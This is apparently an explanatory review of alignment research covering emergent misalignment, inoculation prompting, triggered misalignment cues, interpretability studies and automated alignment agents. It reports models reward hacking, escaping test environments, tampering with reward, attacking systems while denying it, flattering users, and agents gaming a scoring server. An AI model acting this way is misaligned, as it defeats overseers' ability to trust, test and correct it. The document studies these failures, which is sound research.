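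Neither account easily explains why some questions bring out far more misbehaviour than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before the harmful fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This is closer to forecasting than most research on training. They also tried different learning schedules to find one that taught the narrow task equally well with less of the broad harm, but found no strong example.

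### Giving a model permission to cheat

All these experiments deliberately trained models on bad answers. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking could have a similar effect in environments the company uses for real reinforcement learning. An environment is a task and the program that scores it. Models that learned to cheat on these tasks became misaligned more widely.

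According to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic tried to repair the models with ordinary safety training. The misalignment disappeared in tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

Inoculation prompting worked better. Developers add an instruction during training that permits or requests the bad behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. Suppose the invented bookkeeping assistant is rewarded whenever two totals match, and it discovers that it can overwrite one of them. It learns to deceive the client if its instructions call for accurate accounts, but if they allow any method of making the totals match for this exercise, it is doing what it was told.

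Anthropic used the same prompt when its models generated their attempts and when it trained them on those attempts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%. A model that had misbehaved in 20% of tests would then misbehave in 2% to 5%.

There are several explanations of why this works. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that a model learns in pre-training to associate cheating with bad character, and that permission to cheat breaks the association. This explanation fits Betley's control experiment, in which giving a legitimate reason for the insecure code prevented the bad behaviour from spreading, at least in the original tests.

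A second explanation concerns how much training has to change. If a model chooses between two responses and fine-tuning shows it the right one, the push on its preference is proportional to

1 − p

where p is the probability it already gives that response. Without permission, the model might give the cheating response a probability of 2%, so the push is 0.98. With permission, the probability might be 90%, and the push falls to 0.10. The model has much less to learn, so less can spread. (The formula applies to fine-tuning on examples. In reinforcement learning the push also depends on the score and on how often the model tries the response.)

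In the discussion *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?*, a commenter who had worked on the technique gives a stronger version of this. He thinks the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training examples, so training does not strengthen a cheating persona. He had originally expected it to work by keeping the model obedient.

If the first explanation is right, developers should look for an instruction that makes cheating innocent, whereas if the commenter is right, telling the model to be wicked should work just as well. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) offers some evidence for the commenter's explanation. The paper added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data in three settings. This substantially reduced emergent misalignment in all of them, even though the prompt gives the model no innocent reason to behave badly.

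### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

A third, less reassuring explanation is that the model may learn to misbehave only when it sees the inoculation prompt or something like it. Dubiński and colleagues used small fine-tuning experiments to test this for inoculation and other common remedies.

| What the researchers did | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a cue from the training data |
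|---|---|---|---|
| Made 20% of a set of recipes poisonous, all of them for fish | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |
| Mixed 90% insecure code with ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% when answers had to be Python text |
| Trained on insecure code, then on 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% when answers had to be Python text |
| Had users request the insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% when the question mentioned a class |

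The third row mostly supports OpenAI's finding that further training reverses the effect, since so little misbehaviour remained. The last row changes how Betley's control experiment should be interpreted. A good reason for the insecure code had prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but in GPT-4.1 some misalignment remained elsewhere. GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment even with the cue.

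Inoculation could leave much stronger reactions to prompts. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from 90 examples to answer as Adolf Hitler whenever a question had an unusual format. Without inoculation, it gave his name as its own in 31% of answers to questions in that format. The researchers then trained ten copies with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a prompt, seven of them gave the name in at most 1% of answers. When the researchers put the prompt back, nearly all answers gave the name. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in many answers, although it asks for the opposite. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only very similar wording undid its effect.

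Anthropic's reinforcement learning differs from these experiments in ways that probably help. Its models learn from their own attempts, whereas most of Dubiński and colleagues' models learned from text from another source. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, the inoculation prompt brought out misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Harmless prompts with similar wording no longer brought out any misalignment.

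Anthropic's models also reason in writing before they answer. Dubiński and colleagues found that including reasoning in the training data reduced triggered misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. But training on answers from the same reasoning model with the reasoning removed reduced it to 6.3%, so the reasoning itself accounts for only a small part of the improvement. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning.

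Other tests have had mixed results. The post *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that no prompt it tested gave a clean reduction on a set of realistic reward hacks. Anthropic found that longer training sometimes weakened the effect, and that it was hard to predict which prompt would work. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the inoculation to a stage between pre-training and post-training. One version reduced misalignment outside the field of the harmful training from 41% to 17%, but ordinary inoculation prompts did about as well there and better within the field.

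Developers may at least be able to predict which prompts will bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strongest triggers put the model into an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produced. The similarity between these states predicted a trigger's strength better than the similarity between the two prompts' texts did. Developers could use this measure to choose which prompts to test, but they would still have to think of the candidates.

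In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the problem by storing what the model learns from cheating in a separate set of weights. When a monitor detects a hack during training, only those weights change, and the developers delete them when training ends. This could also prevent hacks that the monitor had missed. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

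### What changed in the training of later Claude models

Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has started using inoculation prompting to train production Claude models, but they don't identify the models or give any results from them. The 75% to 90% reduction comes from experimental models, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a comparison of a released Claude model with an otherwise identical one trained without the technique.

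Anthropic has said much more about removing opportunities to cheat. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) does not mention inoculation prompting, but describes how the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments before continuing. In April it paused all changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults including reward hacking and broken tasks.

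To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. The model did not misbehave to the same degree before this training, which is good evidence that the training caused the misbehaviour, because the two versions were otherwise the same.

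However, the misbehaviour spread somewhat differently from what Betley and colleagues had observed. According to the essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model was no worse than an ordinary Claude on tasks without hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the prompt said that its answer would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. The model seems to have learned to do almost anything for a high score, which explains this pattern better than a generally malicious persona does. It is also closer to what Højmark and colleagues measured in o3. Developers who tested only for the malicious persona in OpenAI's study could have missed this behaviour.

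Anthropic had less success when it worked backwards from a fault in a released model. Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real computer systems during a test while maintaining, against strong evidence, that they were simulated. Anthropic searched its models and training data for the source of this biased reasoning but found no single cause. The behaviour did not become more common during reinforcement learning, and adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced it on a held-out test. In a simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks its updated environments may be responsible for the drop, but the newer models differ in many other ways.

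AI systems had a bigger role in this work than in explaining why bad behaviour spreads. To investigate the incidents, Claude read 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler search had picked out. Automated monitors also reviewed every training environment, and people decided what to do about the flagged ones. Some of those people dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Anthropic used the monitors to find where a model could cheat, but its reason to worry about cheating came from experiments that people had designed.

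## Whether people learn from what AI systems find: chess grandmasters and a Diplomacy training run

Most of the tests described so far checked whether an AI system's finding about a model was correct, but few checked whether people who read the finding could then predict the model better. Two studies have measured what people learn. In one, chess grandmasters studied ideas taken from inside a chess program and then tried new puzzles. In the other, volunteers used AI-generated hypotheses about a training run to work out which of two passages came from later in the run.

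### Taking chess ideas out of AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts had still emerged in its network during training. Other parts of a strong network may be less familiar to humans. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%.

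Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that were unfamiliar to humans. Their study is the closest so far to microscope AI, because people took knowledge from a network's internals and used it themselves.

AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores how the game might continue. For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several weaker ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that some idea lay behind the preference, and that the network represented it as a direction v in its internal activity. They looked for the v that solves

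minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺(t) is the network's internal activity t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻(t) is its activity at the same point in a weaker line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, so minimising it favours directions that involve few units. The formulation must also exclude v = 0, which satisfies the condition trivially. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

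The researchers looked for ideas AlphaZero had learned late by using positions where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker.

Most of the directions were no use for teaching, and the researchers filtered out 97.6% of them with a test. They took an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions illustrating an idea, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. In the examples they report, the checkpoint improved more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Short training on the illustrative positions brought it to a level that ordinary self-play had taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps to reach.

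The researchers used a second filter to try to remove ideas people already had. They tried to reconstruct each direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the directions that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

The second filter measures novelty only indirectly, because an idea can be rare in recorded games and still be known to strong players. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaZero's ideas resemble known ones, but they think the way it combines them and when it uses them are new.

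### Four grandmasters

All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four ideas, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

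| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. (The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, but the counts work out at 9 percentage points.)

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn move, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster's score on puzzles using this idea improved from zero out of four to two out of four.

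The players improved on eight of the 13 ideas, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error (a measure of how much such an average varies by luck) of 0.12. That looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least about 0.32 for any set of scores that fits the published counts. A gain this large would still have only about a 2% chance of arising by luck.

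A bigger worry than luck is that every grandmaster had the lesson, so we can't tell how much they would have improved without it. They might have learned only that the expected answers were strange, and then looked harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely because grandmasters search for unusual ideas all the time. The researchers could have tested it by showing some of the grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. They had made that comparison for the AI student, but grandmasters' time was scarce and they preferred to test more ideas. They call the result a proof of concept.

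Chess also made the study much easier to score, because AlphaZero is stronger than the grandmasters, so learning to predict its moves also meant learning to play better. Developers studying a language model can partly reproduce this by running it and seeing what it does, but they have no known correct answers for checking claims about what caused its behaviour.

The grandmasters also learned from examples, without any description of the ideas. Schut and colleagues tried to put the ideas into words, but warned that their descriptions might not capture the ideas fully. Chess players don't need a description, because they only have to use the idea in their games. Developers have to turn what they learn into a change to the data or the reward, and usually have to persuade colleagues to make it. A good feel for how a model behaves would help developers predict what it will do, but they might still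 not know what to change.

### What changed while a model learned Diplomacy

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a problem closer to the one a developer faces. They trained the language model Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers compete for territory by negotiating, forming alliances and sometimes betraying one another. The model improved in one training run but not in another. Each run produced 3,200 games of about 50,000 tokens, far too much for a person to read.

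The researchers used AI tools to propose what had changed over the successful run. In one method, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised a sample of games, then summarised those summaries in batches, and Claude Opus 4.5 read the results and wrote hypotheses. The hypotheses were mostly about broad strategy, for example that the model had become more deceptive or more hostile to Germany.

The other method passed the game transcripts through Gemma 3, a different language model, and used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more or less active as training went on. A language model described these features and grouped similar ones. The groups showed narrower habits that Qwen had developed, such as using royal titles and referring to Napoleon, and some of these increased sharply at step 13. Because the features came from Gemma, they describe the text Qwen wrote and not the computation that produced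 it.

Yan and colleagues then tested the hypotheses in three ways. Three developers of the training environment rated them. Three language models judged which of two 250-token passages came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis to help them. Finally, 32 volunteers did much the same task.

| Source of the hypotheses | Developers' average helpfulness rating (0 to 1) | Significantly helped the AI judges | Volunteers did better with it |
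|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, from summaries | 0.90 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Groups of features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 | Not tested |

The developers liked Claude's hypotheses best, but those hypotheses did worst in both of the other tests. Without help, the volunteers were right 48% of the time, which is about chance. Their accuracy rose to 100% when they knew that the model increasingly divided the map into "my territory" and "your domain". It fell to zero when they knew that the model had less and less trouble submitting its orders. Their average accuracy across all 18 hypotheses was still about 48%.

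The figures for single hypotheses are not very reliable. Each hypothesis had only about 15 responses, apparently including those given without it, on just five pairs of passages. The published gains and losses also all use the same 48% baseline, although the paper describes comparing answers on identical pairs. If the pairs for one hypothesis happened to be hard, that hypothesis would look harmful even if it made no difference.

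The test is also narrow. The developers had rated whether a hypothesis would help them understand the training and was worth exploring, and could explore it in whole games. A volunteer had two short passages and spent about ten minutes on the whole survey. Yan and colleagues suspect that longer texts would help with both kinds of hypothesis, especially Claude's, which often describe plans that span many turns.

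### How a true explanation can make predictions worse

An explanation is convincing if people believe it and want to act on it. It is useful if it improves their predictions or decisions in cases they have not seen. The developers' ratings came close to measuring how convincing the explanations were, and the volunteers' accuracy measured how useful they were.

Some simple arithmetic shows how the two can come apart even when a hypothesis is true. Suppose someone is told that a behaviour increases with training. They pick whichever passage seems to show it as the later one, and guess if both or neither do. Their expected accuracy is

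½ + (l − e)/2

where l is the share of late passages that seem to show the behaviour and e is the share of early ones. If the model uses foreign languages in 2% of early passages and 6% of late ones, its use of them has tripled, but a reader who knows this will be right only 52% of the time. In the real study, several of the pairs for the foreign-language hypothesis contained no foreign language at all.

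Accuracy falls below one half if readers look for the wrong sign. Suppose the model deceives its neighbours in 20% of early games and 40% of late ones. A short passage rarely includes both a promise and the attack that breaks it, so readers go by hostile language instead. But a model that has learned to deceive may sound friendlier. If 30% of early passages sound hostile and only 20% of late ones do, readers will be right 45% of the time, less often than if they had guessed, even though the hypothesis is true. Developers could make the same mistake with a finished model if they were told it had become more deceptive and watched for threats.

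AI judges may not notice when an explanation fails people. A hypothesis about switching to foreign languages raised the AI judges' accuracy by 34 points, but volunteers given a similar one scored 28 points below their usual level. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers chose passages for the AI judges. They took the passage that was supposed to show the behaviour from examples in which the feature was active, so even a false claim that the behaviour had increased could have passed. However, the average benefit was only slightly smaller when they drew both passages at random. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which also uses language models as readers in its interpretability tests, acknowledges that it is unclear how well such tests measure what people can understand.

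A hypothesis can also help a model without helping people. Yan and colleagues gave an untrained copy of Qwen a prompt that described ten of the behaviours, with three sample passages for each. Its average score rose about 14%, from 38.2 to 43.65. The prompt recommended formal non-aggression pacts, even though the volunteers had done worse than usual with that hypothesis. The evidence for the improvement is weaker than it looks. The reported p-value of 0.006 fits 20 games with each prompt, but the paper describes ten, which would give a p-value of roughly 0.05 to 0.07.

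The most useful findings were simple and easy to check. The reward included 0.02 points for each message sent during certain phases, and the model learned to send duplicate messages. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no points. A keyword search confirmed both habits. Developers can learn from this which part of the reward to change, and that a habit can spread from a rewarded action to a similar unrewarded one.

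In another case, the researchers compared the two runs and found that a feature for correctly ending a phase of the game differed between them from step 6 onward, three steps before the rewards did. This would have been a valuable early warning, but they found it after both runs had finished. They left using such features during a live run to future work, and they do not report training another model with a corrected reward.

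### A model that adapts its explanations to the person

Both studies gave people fixed material. The grandmasters could not try a move and see how AlphaZero would reply, an option Schut and colleagues suggest adding. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues go further in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), proposing that the model should do the teaching.

Agentic interpretability is a conversation in which a language model works out what a person knows and actively helps that person understand the model. With inspective methods, by contrast, researchers open up the model and examine it. In one hypothetical chess example, a version of AlphaZero that could talk might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring. It would then set puzzles just beyond what the player could solve alone, and might introduce a new word for an idea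 that chess players have no name for.

Their example for developers is a model trained on a project's whole history, including experimental results, code changes, failures and discussions. It would suggest hypotheses, point out patterns the developers had missed and guide their debugging. In the bookkeeping case, a developer might blame the false assurances on too little arithmetic in the training data. The model could reply that an earlier run with more arithmetic had the same fault, and ask what the developer would expect to see if the client's tone were the cause.

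These examples are all hypothetical, and Kim and colleagues report no experiment. They expect experiments to be difficult because each person's answers change what the model explains next, so no two conversations will be alike. They suggest using language models in place of people during development, though the Diplomacy results are a reason to be cautious about that. For the final test, they propose asking people to predict what the model will do in new cases, or checking whether what people learned helped them improve the model. They acknowledge that methods that explain nothing can also improve a model, which weakens the second test.

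If developers trained a model to teach, the choice of test would matter a great deal. A model rewarded when people felt they understood would learn to be convincing, much as GPT-4o learned to flatter users when their ratings became part of its reward. Rewarding the model when people made correct predictions would be slower and more expensive, but would give it less reason to flatter them.

Kim and colleagues concede that their approach may not suit a model that is deliberately deceptive. A conversation covers only part of what a model does, and the model could leave out what matters most. They recommend inspective methods for high-stakes work such as auditing for hidden goals. The grandmasters did not face this problem, because the researchers themselves extracted the lessons from AlphaZero's internals. A model could use information about its student's beliefs to mislead as well as to teach.

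The proposal also depends on timing. Kim and colleagues argued in June 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and that people should catch up while this was still true. The attacks on real systems by Claude Mythos 5, described earlier, suggest that people may have less time to do so.

Their partial answer is "open-model surgery", in which researchers would question a model while strengthening or switching off parts of its network, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with whatever the changes revealed, and it might slip. But an honest model might contradict itself too, since Kim and colleagues also observe that models do not know why they behave as they do. Researchers who caught a contradiction would still need inspective methods to find out whether the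 model was lying or mistaken.

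## Training methods AI agents found on small models, and the test on Claude Sonnet 4

An AI system can also help build safer models without teaching people anything, by searching for training methods that score well on a test. In 2026, nine Claude agents did this at Anthropic. On small models, their best method scored four times as high as two human researchers' best. But one of the agents' methods made no measurable difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model.

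### Learning from a teacher that knows less

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a model with a less capable teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for a future problem. People may one day have to train models whose work they cannot judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. Nobody can test this directly yet, so the researchers used a small model as the teacher instead of people.

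They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a copy of the strong model on the correct answers. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how close the first student came to the second:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (fully supervised student − weak teacher)

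Suppose the models judge which of two chat answers is better. The weak teacher is right 60% of the time, the student trained on its labels 70%, and the student trained on correct labels 85%. The PGR is (70 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 0.4. A student that copied all the teacher's answers, including its mistakes, would score 0, and one that did worse than the teacher would score below 0.

A student can beat its teacher because pre-training has already taught it much of what the task requires, and the teacher's labels only have to bring this out. With labels from a model about as good as GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its answers. But the results were poor for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, and no method worked in every setting. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group,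 later tried several changes to the training with a teacher of 0.5 billion weights and a student of 8 billion, but none helped consistently across 21 datasets.

The stand-in is also imperfect. Burns and colleagues point out that a future model may know a lot about how people judge things, so it could learn to copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. And calculating a PGR requires the correct answers, which developers would not have for work that humans could not judge.

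### Nine agents and a scoring server

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to train a student, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, to pick the better of two chat answers. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights. Each agent could train models in its own isolated environment but had no access to the correct answers. It sent the student's predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. The agents shared their findings on a forum.

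Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

The people and the agents did not work under equal conditions. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, and they were adapting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and check their scores without limit. The difference in results is so large that more human hours might not have closed it, but nobody tested this.

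People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, and their best PGR was a little under three times the human PGR. Stricter guidance also did harm. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps rushed into full training runs, while agents left to plan their own work first ran small tests of the idea behind a method.

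Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail.

| Method | How it works | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Internal probe and random search | Looks in the student's internal activity for a pattern that separates better answers from worse ones, and trains mostly on examples where the pattern agrees with the teacher. Then adjusts the weights by trial and error until the answers are confident and don't depend on the order of the options | 0.93 |
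| Posterior labelling | Weighs each of the teacher's labels against the student's own opinion | 0.78 |
| Selection by fit | Trains on the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student groups examples internally | 0.75 |
| Confident examples first | Trains on the examples the teacher is sure about, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Softened labels | Makes labels less definite on examples from which the student learned little | 0.62 |

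Some of these ideas resemble ones that people had tried without success. One of the four human-tuned methods also trained on the examples the teacher was sure about, yet none of the four scored above 0.23. EleutherAI had tried dropping examples whose labels disagreed with the student's internal activity, but this did worse than ordinary training. The agents may have found details that matter, or may just have tuned their settings more thoroughly.

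### How posterior labelling corrects the teacher

The posterior-labelling method is worth explaining in full because Wen and colleagues later tried it on Sonnet 4. It has five steps.

1. Ask the untrained student which answer is better, using several wordings and presenting the two answers in both orders. The average gives the student's opinion, and the spread shows how stable that opinion is.
2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, such as those where it is unsure or where the student disagrees. This requires no correct answers, because the method chooses the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most likely.
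3. Combine the teacher's label with the student's opinion to get a probability that the first answer really is better.
4. Train the student on these probabilities in place of the teacher's labels.
5. Use the trained student's opinions, which should now be more accurate, to estimate the teacher's errors again, and repeat the training. The method goes through this cycle twice.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. If the teacher prefers the first answer, the probability that it really is better is

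P = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the student's own estimate of the probability that the first answer is better. The teacher prefers the first answer with probability t when it is better and with probability f when it is worse.

Suppose the student gives the first answer only a 30% chance, and the teacher is unreliable on this kind of example, with t = 0.7 and f = 0.4. Then P is 0.21 / 0.49, or about 43%, so training pushes the student slightly towards the second answer, against the teacher's label. If the teacher were reliable, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, P would be about 79% and training would follow the teacher's label.

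The method can overrule the teacher only if the student favors one answer over the other. When π is 0.5, the student favors neither, and the formula reduces to t / (t + f). This is above one half whenever the teacher is more likely to prefer a better answer than a worse one, so the teacher's choice stands.

### Why a high score was not enough

The researchers tested whether two of the best methods also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, where the models had to judge whether a solution was correct. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still double the human result. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in coding. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student model's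 predictions before training, which were much weaker on code.

The researchers needed new datasets because agents had repeatedly gamed the score, raising it without using the teacher's labels or the student's knowledge. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used such tricks.

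Researchers often check for shortcuts by testing a method on harder examples or examples from another source. Wen and colleagues included such a test for every task, but some shortcuts in mathematics and coding passed it, presumably because both sets of examples shared the same patterns. A method that is fixed in advance and then applied to a different subject cannot rely on those patterns.

Repeated scoring can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose 100 versions of a method all have a true PGR of 0.50, and luck moves each score up or down by about 0.05. The best will score about 0.63, but the extra 0.13 is luck and will not carry over to a new dataset. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

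### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and comparisons of more and less helpful chat answers. The best version improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method was tested on Claude Sonnet 4. In the technical post, Wen and colleagues say it was posterior labelling, which had a PGR of 0.78. In the summary, Anthropic calls it the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats that description. The technical post is probably right, because it is more specific and its explanation of the failure fits posterior labelling. If so, Anthropic has not reported any test on a commercial model of the most effective method, which had a PGR of 0.97.

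The researchers trace the failure to the method's first step. On this data, the base model showed only weak preferences between the answers, so the method had little to correct the labels with. They suspect they drew out the model's opinion poorly, because they only had it choose A or B in a single token. They didn't try letting it reason before choosing, or measuring the probability it gave to longer continuations. Their explanation is plausible, but no experiment has confirmed it.

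It is also hard to tell how bad the result was, because Wen and colleagues don't give a PGR for Sonnet 4. The method recovered half the gap if perfect labels would have raised the score by one point, but a fortieth if they would have raised it by 20.

The agents searched for methods only on small models, not on Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues note that ideas involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small models but might work on more capable ones. Agents that search on small models could therefore reject methods that a successor needs. Sonnet 4 was also older and less capable than the agents, so even a successful test would not have shown that an AI system can improve the training of a model more capable than itself.

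An agent may not notice when its findings stop applying. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tuned the training of an image classifier with 5.8 million weights, then moved on to one with 22 million. Blending pairs of training images lowered the small model's accuracy by 0.68 percentage points but raised the larger model's by 0.77. The agent kept its old settings until a person prompted it to recheck them. The larger model also had to distinguish 100 kinds of image instead of ten, so the difference in size may not have caused the reversal.

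### Hill-climbing without understanding

The agents searched by hill-climbing, trying changes and keeping those that raised the score. Even so, Wen and colleagues say the agents' ideas are understandable and took far less time to check than they would have taken to invent. The agents usually tested which parts of a method mattered and removed the rest. The methods became more complicated early in the search, but later their complexity hardly changed while the scores kept rising.

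A researcher can follow every step of a method without being able to predict where it will fail. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail, and they explained the failures in coding and on Sonnet 4 only after seeing them. Their explanations suggest that methods relying on the student model's untrained judgment will fail where that judgment is weak. A team could test this by measuring that judgment on ten new datasets, predicting the PGR for each, and then running the training. If the predictions were right, people would have learned something from the agents' work that they could use on a successor.

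The researchers don't expect the agents' ideas to stay this easy to follow. They think that if developers reward agents only for results, the agents will eventually produce methods that people struggle to verify, and science will become "merely hill-climbing". They suggest training agents to make their work legible to people.

Like a model trained to teach, agents could learn to be convincing even when they are wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when training rewards research for winning human approval, the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

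Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also see a limit to scores like PGR, because developers cannot safely put a powerful model in a position to cause serious harm just to find out whether it will. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how well the results reflect the model's real behaviour. People designed PGR, but if agents start to design such measures too, a flaw in one could affect all the research that uses it.

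Anthropic accepts that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. It hopes that a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects could be used to train agents for research that is harder to judge. Wen and colleagues also suggest that people could bring their own scientific questions to the agents, such as which details of a method affect its performance. The agents' records of failed attempts would help answer these questions, since researchers seldom publish theirs. The next section covers a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

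### Laws that are meant to extrapolate

Agents can also look for regularities that should hold beyond the experiments they have seen. Developers' existing forecasts of prediction error come from formulas called scaling laws. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss (average prediction error), N is the number of weights, and D is the amount of data. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. Developers fit E, A, B, α and β to small training runs. If α is 0.3 and the term A/N^α adds 0.40 to the loss of a small model, it will add about 0.20 to the loss of a model ten times as large.

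In *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* (2025), Lin and colleagues gave agents the results of completed training runs and asked for a formula to predict larger ones. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *SLDBench v2* that an agent built for the purpose predicted the larger runs better than established human formulas did on the tasks tested.

Meng and colleagues then tested eight agent systems on 30 harder tasks, on which a standard formula did poorly. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average, and negative for worse ones. When the agents could see all the small runs, the systems' median scores were between 0.72 and 0.75. When the agents had to choose which runs to see, and the compute originally used for each counted against a budget, the medians fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. The share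 of attempts that scored zero or less, or produced no score, rose from 11% to 32%.

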